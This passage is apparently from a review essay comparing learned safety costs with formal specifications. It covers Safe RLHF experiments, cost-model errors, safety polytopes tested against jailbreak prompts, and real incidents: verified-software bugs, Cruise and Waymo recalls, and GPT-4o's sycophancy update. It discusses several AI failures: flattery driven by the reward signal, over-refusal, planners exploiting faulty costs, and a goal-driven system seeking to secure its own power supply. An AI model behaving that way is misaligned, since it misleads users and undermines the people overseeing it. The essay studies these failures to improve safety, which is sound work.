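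This looser condition ignores ranks at which the new model is worse. Suppose nine in ten of the reference model's answers cost 0 and the tenth costs 5. If nine in ten of the new model's answers cost −12 and the tenth costs 20, the new model improves by 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 and meets the condition, although its worst answer is much worse. The paper's theorem guarantees a risk reduction of the full threshold only if there are no such reversals, which, according to the paper, typically shrink towards zero as training converges. Designers can give more weight to the ranks with the highest costs. If all the weight were on the worst tenth, the new model in this example would fail the condition.

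The researchers tested seven weightings on a Qwen model with three billion parameters and trained each version three times. They first used the learned cost model to mark answers as safe or unsafe. They then asked GPT-4o-mini whether the new method or Safe RLHF gave less harmful answers to prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests not used in training. Some comparisons were ties.

| Weighting of the ranks | Marked safe by the cost model | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
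|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38% | 40% |
| Around one high rank | 88% | 40% | 32% |
| Worst tail only | 97% | 29% | 25% |
| Rising linearly | 94% | 34% | 29% |
| Wang (a formula for pricing risk) | 96% | 25% | 26% |
| Rising as a power | 96% | 30% | 21% |
| Rising exponentially | 96% | 28% | 20% |

The cost model marked 93% of Safe RLHF's answers as safe, compared with 55% of answers from the model before safety training. Five of the seven versions improved on Safe RLHF by this measure, but the gains were modest on the unseen prompts. The power weighting gave the most consistent gain, with a spread of two to three percentage points between training runs. For several other versions, the spread was larger than the gain.

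Controlling the tail also has drawbacks. The version that considered only the worst tail had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, even though the cost model classified more of its answers as safe. The learned reward model gave that version, the linear version and the version that concentrated on a single high rank lower helpfulness scores than Safe RLHF.

No weighting helps with a harm that never turns up in the sample. If a model gives a catastrophic answer once in 10,000 replies, a sample of 4,000 will miss it 67% of the time. The upper bound U will miss it too, because neither the average nor the standard deviation reflects a severe case that isn't in the sample.

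### When the learned cost is wrong

All of these limits depend on the cost model, so it matters how often people agree with it. For *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, the researchers trained a new cost model on 2,500 answers people had labelled safe or unsafe, with no comparisons between answers. They then used two language models to answer 1,000 prompts, scored the answers with both cost models, and had human experts check the answers each cost model had marked as safe.

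| Language model | Cost model | Marked safe | Experts agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 |
| Safe RLHF | New | 786 | 714 |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | New | 898 | 842 |

When either cost model marked an answer as safe, the experts agreed more than 90% of the time, but the two models differed in what they rejected. Safe RLHF's cost model flagged as unsafe at least 628 of its own language model's answers that the experts considered safe. In one example, a user wanted to get sensitive information out of government databases, and the language model refused, calling the idea dangerous and unethical. The cost model scored this refusal as unsafe, apparently because of its vocabulary.

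The researchers also used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones containing alarming words. On Safe RLHF's answers, its own cost model scored 0.07 out of 1, the new one 0.91 and human judges 0.89. Random guessing between two verdicts should score well above 0.07, so Safe RLHF's cost model may have ranked the answers reasonably well but had its cut-off in the wrong place. In the 2026 experiments by Chittepu and colleagues, a rebuilt cost model marked 93% of Safe RLHF's answers as safe, compared with 9% in this study. The prompts and models differed, but the gap is so wide that a percentage of "safe" answers means little unless readers know who or what set the cut-off.

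*Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that comparisons could push a harmless answer's cost above zero by requiring it to rank above another harmless answer, since five answers to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels. This argument counts each label once, but the loss that Dai and colleagues use includes the labels of both answers in every comparison. When a harmless answer has a cost of zero, its label lowers that cost with a gradient of size 0.5 per comparison, while a comparison with a less costly answer raises it with a gradient smaller than 0.5. The cost should therefore settle below zero if training minimises the loss fully. The objection is stronger for the later cost models that learn from comparisons alone.

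Optimisation makes errors in a cost model more serious. Suppose a language model writes ten equally harmful answers, and the cost model's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest score will be about 1.5 below the true cost on average. With 100 answers, it will be about 2.5 below, so the measured cost keeps falling while the harm stays the same. To limit this during training, developers usually penalise the language model for moving far from the model it started as.

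The published experiments contain signs of this over-optimisation, though none isolates it. In the July 2026 experiment, raising λ from 0 to 0.6 and then to 2 clearly changed the learned scores, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the selected answers hardly changed. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* compared its new method with Safe RLHF on 120 unseen prompts written to get round safety training. The new cost model, which was also used to train the new method, marked 106 of that method's answers as safe, but only 22 of Safe RLHF's. People who compared the two methods on a broader set of 1,172 prompts found the new method less harmful in 58% of cases and more harmful in 39%. This improvement is much smaller than the one measured by the cost model, though part of the gap may come from the different prompts.

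### A learned constraint that people can partly inspect

A single cost gives no reason for its verdict. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, replace it with a set of constraints called a Safety Polytope. A polytope is a region with flat sides, or facets, and each facet here is one inequality:

φ_k · f ≤ ξ_k

A small extra network, meant to separate different concepts, computes the list of numbers f from the language model's internal activity. Training fits the direction φ_k and threshold ξ_k of every facet to examples labelled only as safe or unsafe. Before the model produces each token, software checks all the inequalities. If one fails, the software looks for the smallest change to the internal activity that brings the model back inside the region.

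The researchers tested the method on three models with nine kinds of prompts designed to bypass safety training. The average success rate of these prompts fell from 12.9% to 0.3% for Llama 2, from 55.8% to 3.3% for Ministral and from 27.6% to 11.8% for Qwen2. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, hardly changed.

Some facets had a recognisable meaning, although the algorithm had no information about categories of harm. In a test with six words related to child abuse, one facet responded only to "kidnap" and another mostly to "bully". Without the extra network, a single facet was strongly associated with eight of 14 categories. So a reviewer can sometimes see which kind of harm triggered an intervention, and could notice if no facet responded to an important harm. But many facets were rarely active, and a facet's response to one word does not give a reviewer a definition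 to check.

How a constraint is enforced can matter as much as the constraint itself. When the researchers had Ministral reject any request that the polytope classified as unsafe, instead of steering the answer, its MMLU accuracy fell from 63.4% to 28.5%. The other two models had no comparable drop. Steering avoids this over-refusal, but it made Ministral's answers incoherent under many of the attacks. Incoherent answers are harmless, so they may account for some of the improvement in the success rate.

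Accuracy on labelled examples did not reliably indicate how well a method protected the models. An ordinary neural network classified 97.3% of Llama 2's test examples correctly, compared with 91.2% for the polytope, but Chen and colleagues report that the polytope was considerably better at steering the models to safe answers. The polytope method has no formal guarantee. Code checks its inequalities exactly, as it would check a formal rule, but their meaning depends on learned features.

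### Policies that a model reads

A language model can also read a written policy and judge answers against it, as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (October 2025) does. The main advantage is that developers can change the policy without retraining the model. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* instead trained a cost model on 2,500 labels, which marked any content that could assist malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user's stated intention. Under this rule, working instructions for picking a lock are unsafe even if the user is a novelist. To make an exception for fiction, the researchers would have to review the labels and retrain the cost model. With a model that reads the policy, they could add a sentence and test the result the same day.

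A written policy should work better than a trained classifier when a harm is new and few labelled examples exist. The classifier should do better when developers have thousands of reliable labels, because it can learn distinctions that nobody has put into words. It is usually also smaller and faster, which matters if it has to check every message.

Readers may not apply a written policy as intended. The GPT judges in these experiments could have the same problem, since they also follow written instructions about what to assess. In the July 2026 study, GPT-4o-mini rated helpfulness and harmlessness separately, from 1 to 10. Across the methods and weights tested, its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned reward and cost models. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o-mini tends to merge the two qualities into one impression of how good an answer is. This would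 explain why its ratings changed little with λ, and would mean that a dangerous answer could get a better harmlessness score for being clear and well organised. However, the learned models are not a neutral standard, and the study had no human ratings to compare with either set of scores.

Policies can also contradict themselves. AI companies publish specifications, written mostly in plain English, of how their models should behave. Suppose one principle requires helping adults with lawful requests and another forbids giving information that makes a crime easier. The novelist's question falls under both. One model might answer it and another refuse, and the specification would support either response. A formal specification with the same conflict would have no solution, so the verifier would expose it. A language model produces an answer anyway, and the developers may not find out that the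 policy left the choice open until they compare many answers to similar questions.

### Formal rules for an agent's actions

Formal rules become practical when a language model acts as an agent, using software tools to do things such as look up records or issue refunds. A tool call has a fixed format, with a name and a set of values, so code can read it without interpreting prose. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* describes customer-service rules that apply to such calls. One such rule might be that the agent may open a customer's file only after that customer has passed an identity check. A program enforces this rule by keeping a list of the customers who have passed and comparing every request with it.

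If all tool calls go through this program and the list is correct, the agent cannot break the rule, however persuasive a user is. A learned guard gives weaker protection. If it catches 99% of forbidden calls and its errors are independent, an agent that makes 100 forbidden attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. In practice the errors will not be independent, and a call that gets past the guard once may get past it every time.

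A checker can also be too cautious. A customer who has lost the phone needed for the identity check cannot get help, even if a human employee would have confirmed their identity another way. A checker that only blocks tool calls will also leave some tasks unfinished. Telling the agent which condition is missing can avoid many of these failures, because the agent can then ask for identification and try again.

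The rule covers only the order of two actions. After a successful identity check, the agent could still email the file to the wrong address or give the customer dangerous medical advice. The developers could add a formal rule about addresses, because code can compare the recipient with the address on file. Code can enforce "never send a message that contains dangerous medical advice" only if a person, a learned classifier or a language model with a written policy decides which messages do, and the rule would be only as reliable as that decision.

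## What deployed systems show

Developers of a deployed system have no list of harms to test for, so they learn about gaps from crashed servers, traffic cameras and complaints. A few cases, involving software with machine-checked proofs, driverless cars and a chatbot, are documented publicly in enough detail to trace from the original rule or training signal to the repair. None of them provides a direct comparison between a learned safety cost and a formal safety specification, and there is no public sign that anyone formally verified the driving rules.

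### Bugs in verified software

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). Each prototype keeps copies of the same data on several servers.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
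|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the proved program to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely saved the new one |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's did not require a server to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| The proved protocols for keeping the copies consistent | 0 | |

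Finding zero protocol bugs is impressive because such protocols are hard to get right. The same researchers counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports on four unverified systems, with at least one in each system.

Networks sometimes deliver the same request twice. IronFleet's code discarded the duplicates, but its specification did not require this. When researchers changed seven lines to switch this protection off, the verifier still accepted the program. If a hospital ran its robots on such a system, a duplicated message could send a patient a second dose of a drug without violating anything the engineers had proved. The developers replied that they already knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug. They explained it in a source code comment but did not add the requirement to the specification.

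Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang, which operators would notice. Neither specification bug changed what the existing servers did, so no user could have reported it. But the visible bugs were not always easy to fix. A Verdi server that had missed about 200 requests crashed when it tried to catch up, because a buffer was too small. When a server had missed about 2,500 requests, the server sending it updates stopped answering clients. After both problems were fixed, Fonseca and colleagues found that the sending server ran out of memory and crashed if the other server had missed more than 500,000 requests.

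A more recent case is libcrux, Cryspen's cryptography library. Its developers had formally verified many of the core modules, but not a fallback routine for processors that lack a certain instruction. According to Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography auditing firm, the engineer Filippo Valsorda reported in November 2025 that the same starting value produced different keys and signatures on two machines. The fallback had passed the wrong arguments to a calculation. A new release corrected the error. The public advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025), is dated 4 December, so the repair took about five weeks at most.

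That failure showed because two outputs that should have matched did not. An error in the library's specification lasted much longer. On 12 February 2026, Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, wrote on Cryspen's behalf that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. The reply, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), listed three errors in the specification and proofs. One was in the formula for expanding a compressed number x, which should be

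(3329 × x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d, rounded down

where d is the number of bits in the compressed number. Adding half the divisor makes the division round to the nearest whole number. The specification instead added 1,664, which is the right constant for a neighbouring formula. With d = 1 and x = 0, it gives 832 when the answer should be 0.

The running code used the correct formula, so this error harmed nobody. A proof that the code matched the specification should have failed and exposed the error, but by default the project's build accepted that proof without checking it. The error had been there for 18 months. The two companies were in a bitter public dispute at the time, which is a reason to be careful with Symbolic Software's account of Cryspen's conduct, but anyone can check the error itself by redoing the arithmetic.

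*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), also from Symbolic Software, counts 13 vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Bhargavan describes a similar pattern in HACL*, an older verified library that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers found errors in the specifications twice in nine years, while bugs in the unverified, platform-specific code were more common. Repairs can be quick once somebody reports a problem. Cryspen merged the correction to a faulty signature check about two weeks after Symbolic Software published it.

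Bugs outside what was proved keep turning up with newer tools too. In a test that jmason.ie (2026) describes, the language model Claude helped run a compression program 105 million times. The program had been proved correct in the language Lean. The test found a way to crash the program, which no specification had ruled out, and a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the proofs assume is correct. It found no memory errors in the proved code.

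### The Cruise collision

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. After a collision, its cars were supposed to leave the traffic lane and stop at the roadside, which engineers call reaching a minimal risk condition. The rule was reasonable because stranded robotaxis had blocked streets and obstructed emergency crews. But it did not require the car to wait until the software had accounted for everyone nearby.

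On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses the investigation reports that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what happened next. The robotaxi hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it began driving to the roadside with her underneath. It dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h before the software detected that a wheel was slipping and stopped the car. If the software had not detected the slip, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres.

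Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the software misjudged where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. It classified a run-over as a side impact and so applied a rule suited to a minor scrape. The choice of written rule depended on the car's perception, but a more conservative rule could have covered all three errors without anyone predicting them. Koopman recommends that the car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision. In this case, staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving by then.

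The remote contractors saw and heard the collision almost at once. Cruise nevertheless labelled it minor 20 minutes later, and its crisis team did not establish that the car had dragged the woman until 3.45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash. California suspended the company's permits on 24 October. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles on 2 November, a month after the collision. It had already suspended driverless service, so there was little chance to see whether the repair worked on the road.

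Before the collision, the woman walked across the Cruise car's lane. During those 2.6 seconds, the car more than doubled its speed because a machine-learning model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The prediction was correct, but California's rules require drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and the extra speed left the car less time to react when she was thrown back.

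The evidence has a weakness: the law firm that led the investigation had both Cruise and General Motors as clients (Smith, 2024). Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports present Cruise as favorably as possible. If they do, the damaging technical details are easier to believe, but the contents of the redacted passages remain unknown.

### Waymo and the school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. The robotaxi company Waymo had programmed its cars to do so and had also given them features to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US vehicle safety regulator NHTSA, explains how the two requirements conflicted. A car would stop for a bus, the software would classify the car as blocking the bus, and the car would drive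 on past the stop arm.

The software lacked a firm order of priority, which a rulebook supplies. The features for priority vehicles had been in place for some time without causing this problem. It appeared only after an August 2025 update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The filing does not state whether that predictor is a neural network, or whether the priorities are written rules, learned costs or a mixture.

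Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October. They finished installing a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November. The new software no longer prioritized getting out of the way over staying stopped for the bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

The violations continued after the correction. By 1 December the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded its 20th, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were boarding and leaving buses, but the company refused. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened afterwards. Waymo replied that it had made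 significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

At least one later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and prompted remote staff to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past. The preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus. Ranking the rules correctly could not have prevented this, because the rule about school buses can take effect only if a person or the system recognises one.

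### Waymo and the flooded road

Waymo handled another gap by restricting where its cars could go. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit detected water that might be too deep to cross. It slowed down but kept going, because the software's response to this hazard on faster roads did not include stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022, so the gap may have gone unnoticed for four years.

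The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to keep the cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. This conservative rule lost the company some business but did not require its engineers to know what depth of water was unsafe. When Waymo filed the report on 6 May, it was still developing the final repair.

### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla's recall report 22V-037, filed in early 2022, describes a function that deliberately departed from the legal requirement to make a full stop. The "rolling stop" function in its driver-assistance software let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) if it detected no other road users nearby. Tesla introduced the function in October 2020 and agreed to disable it in January 2022, after meetings with the regulator. The repair was simple because engineers could switch off a named function. A year later, another Tesla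 recall listed several faults, including entering junctions with stop signs without fully stopping, so removing the function had not eliminated every form of the behaviour.

Tesla has since described its city driving software as a single neural network trained on video, which replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. In October 2025 the regulator opened a further investigation after 58 incident reports. If such a network runs a red light, engineers may have no function to disable and have to retrain it instead. But Tesla has not published enough for outsiders to tell which written safeguards remain around the network, or which part failed in any of the 58 cases.

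### A reward signal that favoured flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. The problem was a learned reward signal rather than a safety cost, but both are functions fitted to people's judgements and can miss what those judgements leave out.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that a sycophantic model update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

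For example, suppose a frank answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 2 points lower on users' ratings. If training adds the ratings to the main signal with a weight w, the flattering answer wins when w exceeds 0.5. The frank answer therefore still wins at a weight of 0.4 but loses at 0.6.

OpenAI's updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company's usual tests had looked good, and most people in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company's written guidelines already prohibited the model from flattering people, but OpenAI had no pre-release test that measured whether the model followed this rule.

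OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. Two days later, it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. It could do this without first working out which change was responsible. But users also lost whatever the update had improved, and OpenAI still had to find the cause before it could train a better version. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and let such concerns block a release.

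### How visible and repairable the failures were

| Case | What was missing | Who noticed | First effective response | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | Carry out each request only once | Outside researchers | A comment in the code | The requirement stayed out |
| libcrux fallback | A proof or test on some processors | An outside engineer | New release, about five weeks at most | Reviewers found other errors |
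| Cruise | Account for people before moving | Remote staff, at once | Recall after a month | Driverless service was suspended |
| Waymo, school buses | Staying stopped comes first | Waymo's monitoring and school districts | New software after eight weeks | More violations |
| Waymo, floods | Stop for deep water on fast roads | Waymo | Restrictions the same day | Final repair pending in May 2026 |
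| GPT-4o | A test for flattery | Users and OpenAI | New instructions after two days | OpenAI restored the old model |

In nearly every case, people could state the missing requirement in one sentence after seeing the failure. This favours written rules, because such a sentence can go straight into a specification, but a written requirement was seldom enough on its own. Waymo's cars still had to recognise a bus, and OpenAI's system failed even though the company had already written the right requirement.

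The speed of the response depended more on what the developers could fall back on than on whether the faulty part was written or learned. OpenAI had kept the old model, and Waymo could close roads to its cars remotely. Cruise's remote staff had the information they needed within seconds, but the car acted before they could intervene.

Changes to a system also caused several of the failures. An update to Waymo's predictor disrupted its cars' behaviour around buses, and training meant to make GPT-4o more responsive made it flatter people. Verification should help, since developers can rerun every proof after each change. In libcrux, however, a change meant to fill in a missing proof added a false proof that 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit. The build accepted the false proof because it did not check that file by default.

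### The limits of incident evidence

Reported failures are a selected sample because some failures are easier to detect than others. The Austin school bus in the January incident carried cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arm. A district without such cameras would report fewer violations even if the cars behaved no better there. Flattery from a chatbot is also easy for users to recognise and post online. If an update had instead made its medical advice slightly more reckless, users might not have noticed for months.

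The public record probably undercounts errors in learned safety costs relative to errors in written specifications. Anyone can read the specification of an open-source library and publish an error that has never hurt anybody, as Symbolic Software did. Companies rarely publish their learned costs or the labels used to train them, so errors in those surface only after they affect behaviour. Knox and colleagues audited published driving rewards, but outsiders cannot do the same for a robotaxi company's private ones.

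How often Waymo's cars encountered a stopped school bus is also mostly unknown. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding 2 million a week, which led the regulator to consider other, unreported school bus incidents highly likely. But the violation rate for this rule depends on the number of encounters with stopped school buses, not on miles driven. Twenty violations in Austin would be a rate of 2% if there had been 1,000 encounters, and 0.02% if there had been 100,000.

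The same gap makes the citation-free period hard to interpret. If no violation occurs in n independent encounters, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence, or about one in 1,000 after 3,000 encounters. Citations may also be absent because schools close for the summer or because no camera or police officer saw a violation.

After a crash, it is often impossible to tell which component failed. In January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at about 27 km/h braked but hit a child who had come out quickly from between two cars near a school in Santa Monica, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). She reported minor injuries. The preliminary findings do not establish whether a written speed rule allowed too high a speed near a school, a learned prediction missed the child, or the car was too close for any software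 to stop it in time.

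## Architectures that combine written and learned parts

Most real systems contain both written rules and learned predictions, which is partly why investigators often cannot say which one caused a crash. The two best-known proposals for building safe AI from the ground up also combine written and learned parts. Yann LeCun proposes machines that minimise a fixed cost with the help of a learned one. The guaranteed safe AI programme starts from a machine-checked specification but allows neural networks inside it. In both designs, the written part depends on a learned part for information about what is happening in the world.

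### A fixed cost and a learned critic

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an AI system made of separate modules. A perception module estimates the current state, a world model predicts what each action would lead to, and a cost module gives every predicted state a number. An actor module then searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total:

minimise over a[0], …, a[T−1]: Σ C(s[t]), where s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])

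The cost C has two parts. Designers hard-wire the first, the intrinsic cost, which measures immediate discomfort. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints as examples. The second is a critic, a neural network that learns to predict future intrinsic cost, much as a safety critic predicts later failure. If the hospital robot waits in a doorway, its intrinsic cost may be zero at that moment, but the critic can raise the total because earlier waits there ended in collisions with gurneys.

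Slides from a lecture by LeCun (2022) split both parts into several terms. With adjustable weights u and v, the cost of a state is

C(s) = Σ u_i × IC_i(s) + Σ v_j × TC_j(s)

where the IC terms are hard-wired and the TC terms are trainable. Another module, the configurator, adjusts the cost to suit the task. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immune to learning and to outside modification, so that the system's behaviour cannot drift. The price is that repairs become harder. If the designers forgot a harm, they cannot correct the cost by training and have to replace the module.

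According to *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an early analysis of the proposal, LeCun also wants cost terms that act as safety guardrails, but he does not specify what they are or how the configurator learns to adjust them. A guardrail inside a weighted sum is only a penalty, like those in SafeDQN. If the configurator halves the penalty's weight, the robot will cause the same harm to save half as much time. The learned configurator can therefore weaken a guardrail even when learning cannot change the guardrail itself, unless the designers make the guardrail a hard limit on the search or fix its weight too.

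A second way around the guardrail is for the robot to act without searching through plans. Searching through many plans is slow, so the slides describe a faster policy that the system trains to copy the results of earlier searches. When the robot acts on this policy alone, it does not calculate the cost of an action before taking it, so the guardrail protects people only to the extent that the policy copies those results accurately.

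### What to write in the fixed cost

The best-developed criticism is *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023). Steve Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, argues that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make a capable system care about people or stay under their control.

Byrnes first considers hunger, pain and curiosity, three drives LeCun suggests that are easy to write. An engineer could implement hunger by reading the battery level, for example. But a system with the goal of keeping its battery full has a reason to secure its own power supply if it can predict that people might not recharge it. The same reasoning applies to pain and curiosity, and to many useful goals such as designing a better solar cell, so removing the three drives would not solve the problem. Byrnes also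 thinks a system may need curiosity to learn at all.

The drives that are supposed to produce kindness are much harder to write. LeCun mentions finding people's joy rewarding and their pain unpleasant, but no sensor measures joy. Byrnes supplies the missing steps, in which people label video frames with scores for questions such as "Are nearby humans experiencing joy?" and "Is a human in pain right now?". Engineers then train a network to predict a weighted average of the scores, freeze it and put it inside the intrinsic cost. On this reading, the "fixed" part of the architecture is a learned safety cost that keeps all the errors it had when the engineers froze it.

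A planner would then search for states that the frozen network scores well. In Byrnes's example, people strapped to beds on a constant supply of heroin thank the machine and appear joyful, so the network might give the scene nearly perfect scores. The critic adds another source of error, because it has to estimate the cost of plans unlike any the system has tried. A planner that considers a very wide range of plans will tend to find those that either the network or the critic wrongly scores well.

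Byrnes has no experiment to support the heroin example, and he accepts that LeCun may have had a different method in mind. The mechanism is still plausible, because the experiments with language models showed signs of it under far weaker optimisation. His argument also depends on the designers needing concepts such as joy. For a warehouse robot that moves boxes behind a fence, an engineer could write an adequate intrinsic cost from contact forces and distances, and the objection would be much weaker.

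### A fixed cost that reads changing representations

A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that the intrinsic cost would probably read the latent state, the list of numbers with which the perception module and world model summarise a scene, rather than raw video. Byrnes replied that this might make the scoring network more robust, but it raises another problem because the latent state changes as the world model learns, while the cost that reads it has to stay the same.

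Suppose the latent state has two numbers, z₁ for how close the nearest person is and z₂ for how bright the floor is, and the fixed cost is z₁. If further training leads the perception module to store brightness in z₁ and closeness in z₂, the fixed cost will penalise bright floors instead of closeness to people. The usual tests won't detect this if the world model has adapted to the swap, because its predictions will be as accurate as before.

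Real changes would be more gradual and harder to see. Engineers can prevent them by freezing the perception module, but then the robot can't learn to recognise anything new. They can instead refit the cost after each update, but then it is no longer fixed. One commenter proposed letting the world model change only slowly, perhaps not much over five years, so that people and safety tools could keep up. An easier safeguard would be to keep a set of labelled scenes, recompute their costs after every update and reject any update that changes whether a scene is judged safe, though this would catch only changes that affect those scenes.

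A reader raises the same question in the discussion of *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, asking how designers could reliably point to anything in a shifting world model. The analysis itself gives more reason for hope, because the system plans explicitly and people who can read the world model's states could inspect a plan for catastrophic outcomes before the system carries it out. This check isn't possible for a network that maps camera images straight to motor commands.

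### LeCun's replies

LeCun has answered this sort of criticism in general terms. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes a 2023 passage in which he compared the debate to worrying about engine safety in 1920. He expects engineers to make AI safe through repeated refinement, as they did with cars and aircraft, and he thinks mistakes may hurt some people but will not wipe out humanity. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports his view that objective-driven systems with built-in guardrails will be safe by construction. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a Paris talk in which he contrasted systems that are controllable "by design" with language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning.

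LeCun's 2026 statements mostly concern prediction. In an April lecture, he said that producing actions without being able to predict their consequences is potentially dangerous, according to Brown University (2026). He told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that predicting consequences is the only way to build a reliable agent. (Gamble's firm has invested in AMI Labs, the company LeCun now chairs.) In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes intelligent problem-solving as a search plus a component that checks whether a proposed answer is good. He expects people to remain the "boss" of AI systems, even ones that are better at research, and to keep telling them what to work on.

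Neither interview explains what the checking component should contain to judge whether a plan harms somebody. LeCun is right that a system needs predictions to avoid harm, since a shield can't block a dangerous action whose effects nobody can foresee. But accurate predictions also help a planner reach states that a faulty cost function wrongly scores as acceptable. A better world model therefore doesn't answer Byrnes's objection, which is about the cost function.

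The comparison with aircraft is stronger, but it depends on the failures being visible and survivable. Engineers could study each crashed aeroplane and correct the next one. Byrnes doubts that developers could do the same with a planner that exploits its own cost function, because making networks robust against such searches is an unsolved problem, even with a reproducible test case. The history of bridges offers some support to both sides, since builders improved both through repeated failure and by learning to calculate in advance whether a bridge would stand. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade after engineers developed a deeper theory.

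### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want such calculations for AI. They define a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative guarantee, which a verifier produces from a world model and a safety specification. The guarantee can be a proof, a probability bound, or an estimate that converges to such a bound with more computation. The specification should reflect the risks that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The AI system can be an uninterpretable neural network, because the guarantee covers its outputs or behaviour.

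They rank specifications by how much safety each would give if the designers got it right. The examples in the right-hand column apply the ranking to the hospital robot.

| Level | Specification | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The robot has no statement of harm |
| 1 | Human judges use their intuitions | Nurses rate recorded trips |
| 2 | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | "Stay out of the way of clinical staff" |
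| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Keep half a metre away or stand still |
| 4 | Logic at the top, learned components underneath | Clear the doorway within 30 seconds of a call, where a network decides what "clear" looks like |
| 5 | Parts that AI writes and people audit | AI drafts rules for doors, lifts and wet floors, and engineers check each one |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A definition of harm to patients that includes delay and distress |
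| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want | Nobody knows how to write this |

The ranking assumes success, so it does not show which level would do the least damage if it failed. A flawed definition of harm at level 6 could easily do more damage than a correct distance rule at level 3, especially if staff trusted the definition more.

Level 4 combines the written and learned approaches most directly. A verifier can prove that the robot's controller satisfies the doorway rule, G (call ⇒ F[0,30] clear), while treating "clear" as an undefined symbol. A neural network then classifies the doorway as clear or not from camera images. If the network mistakes a half-blocked doorway for a clear one, the robot can stop there and keep a gurney from getting through, even though the proof is still correct.

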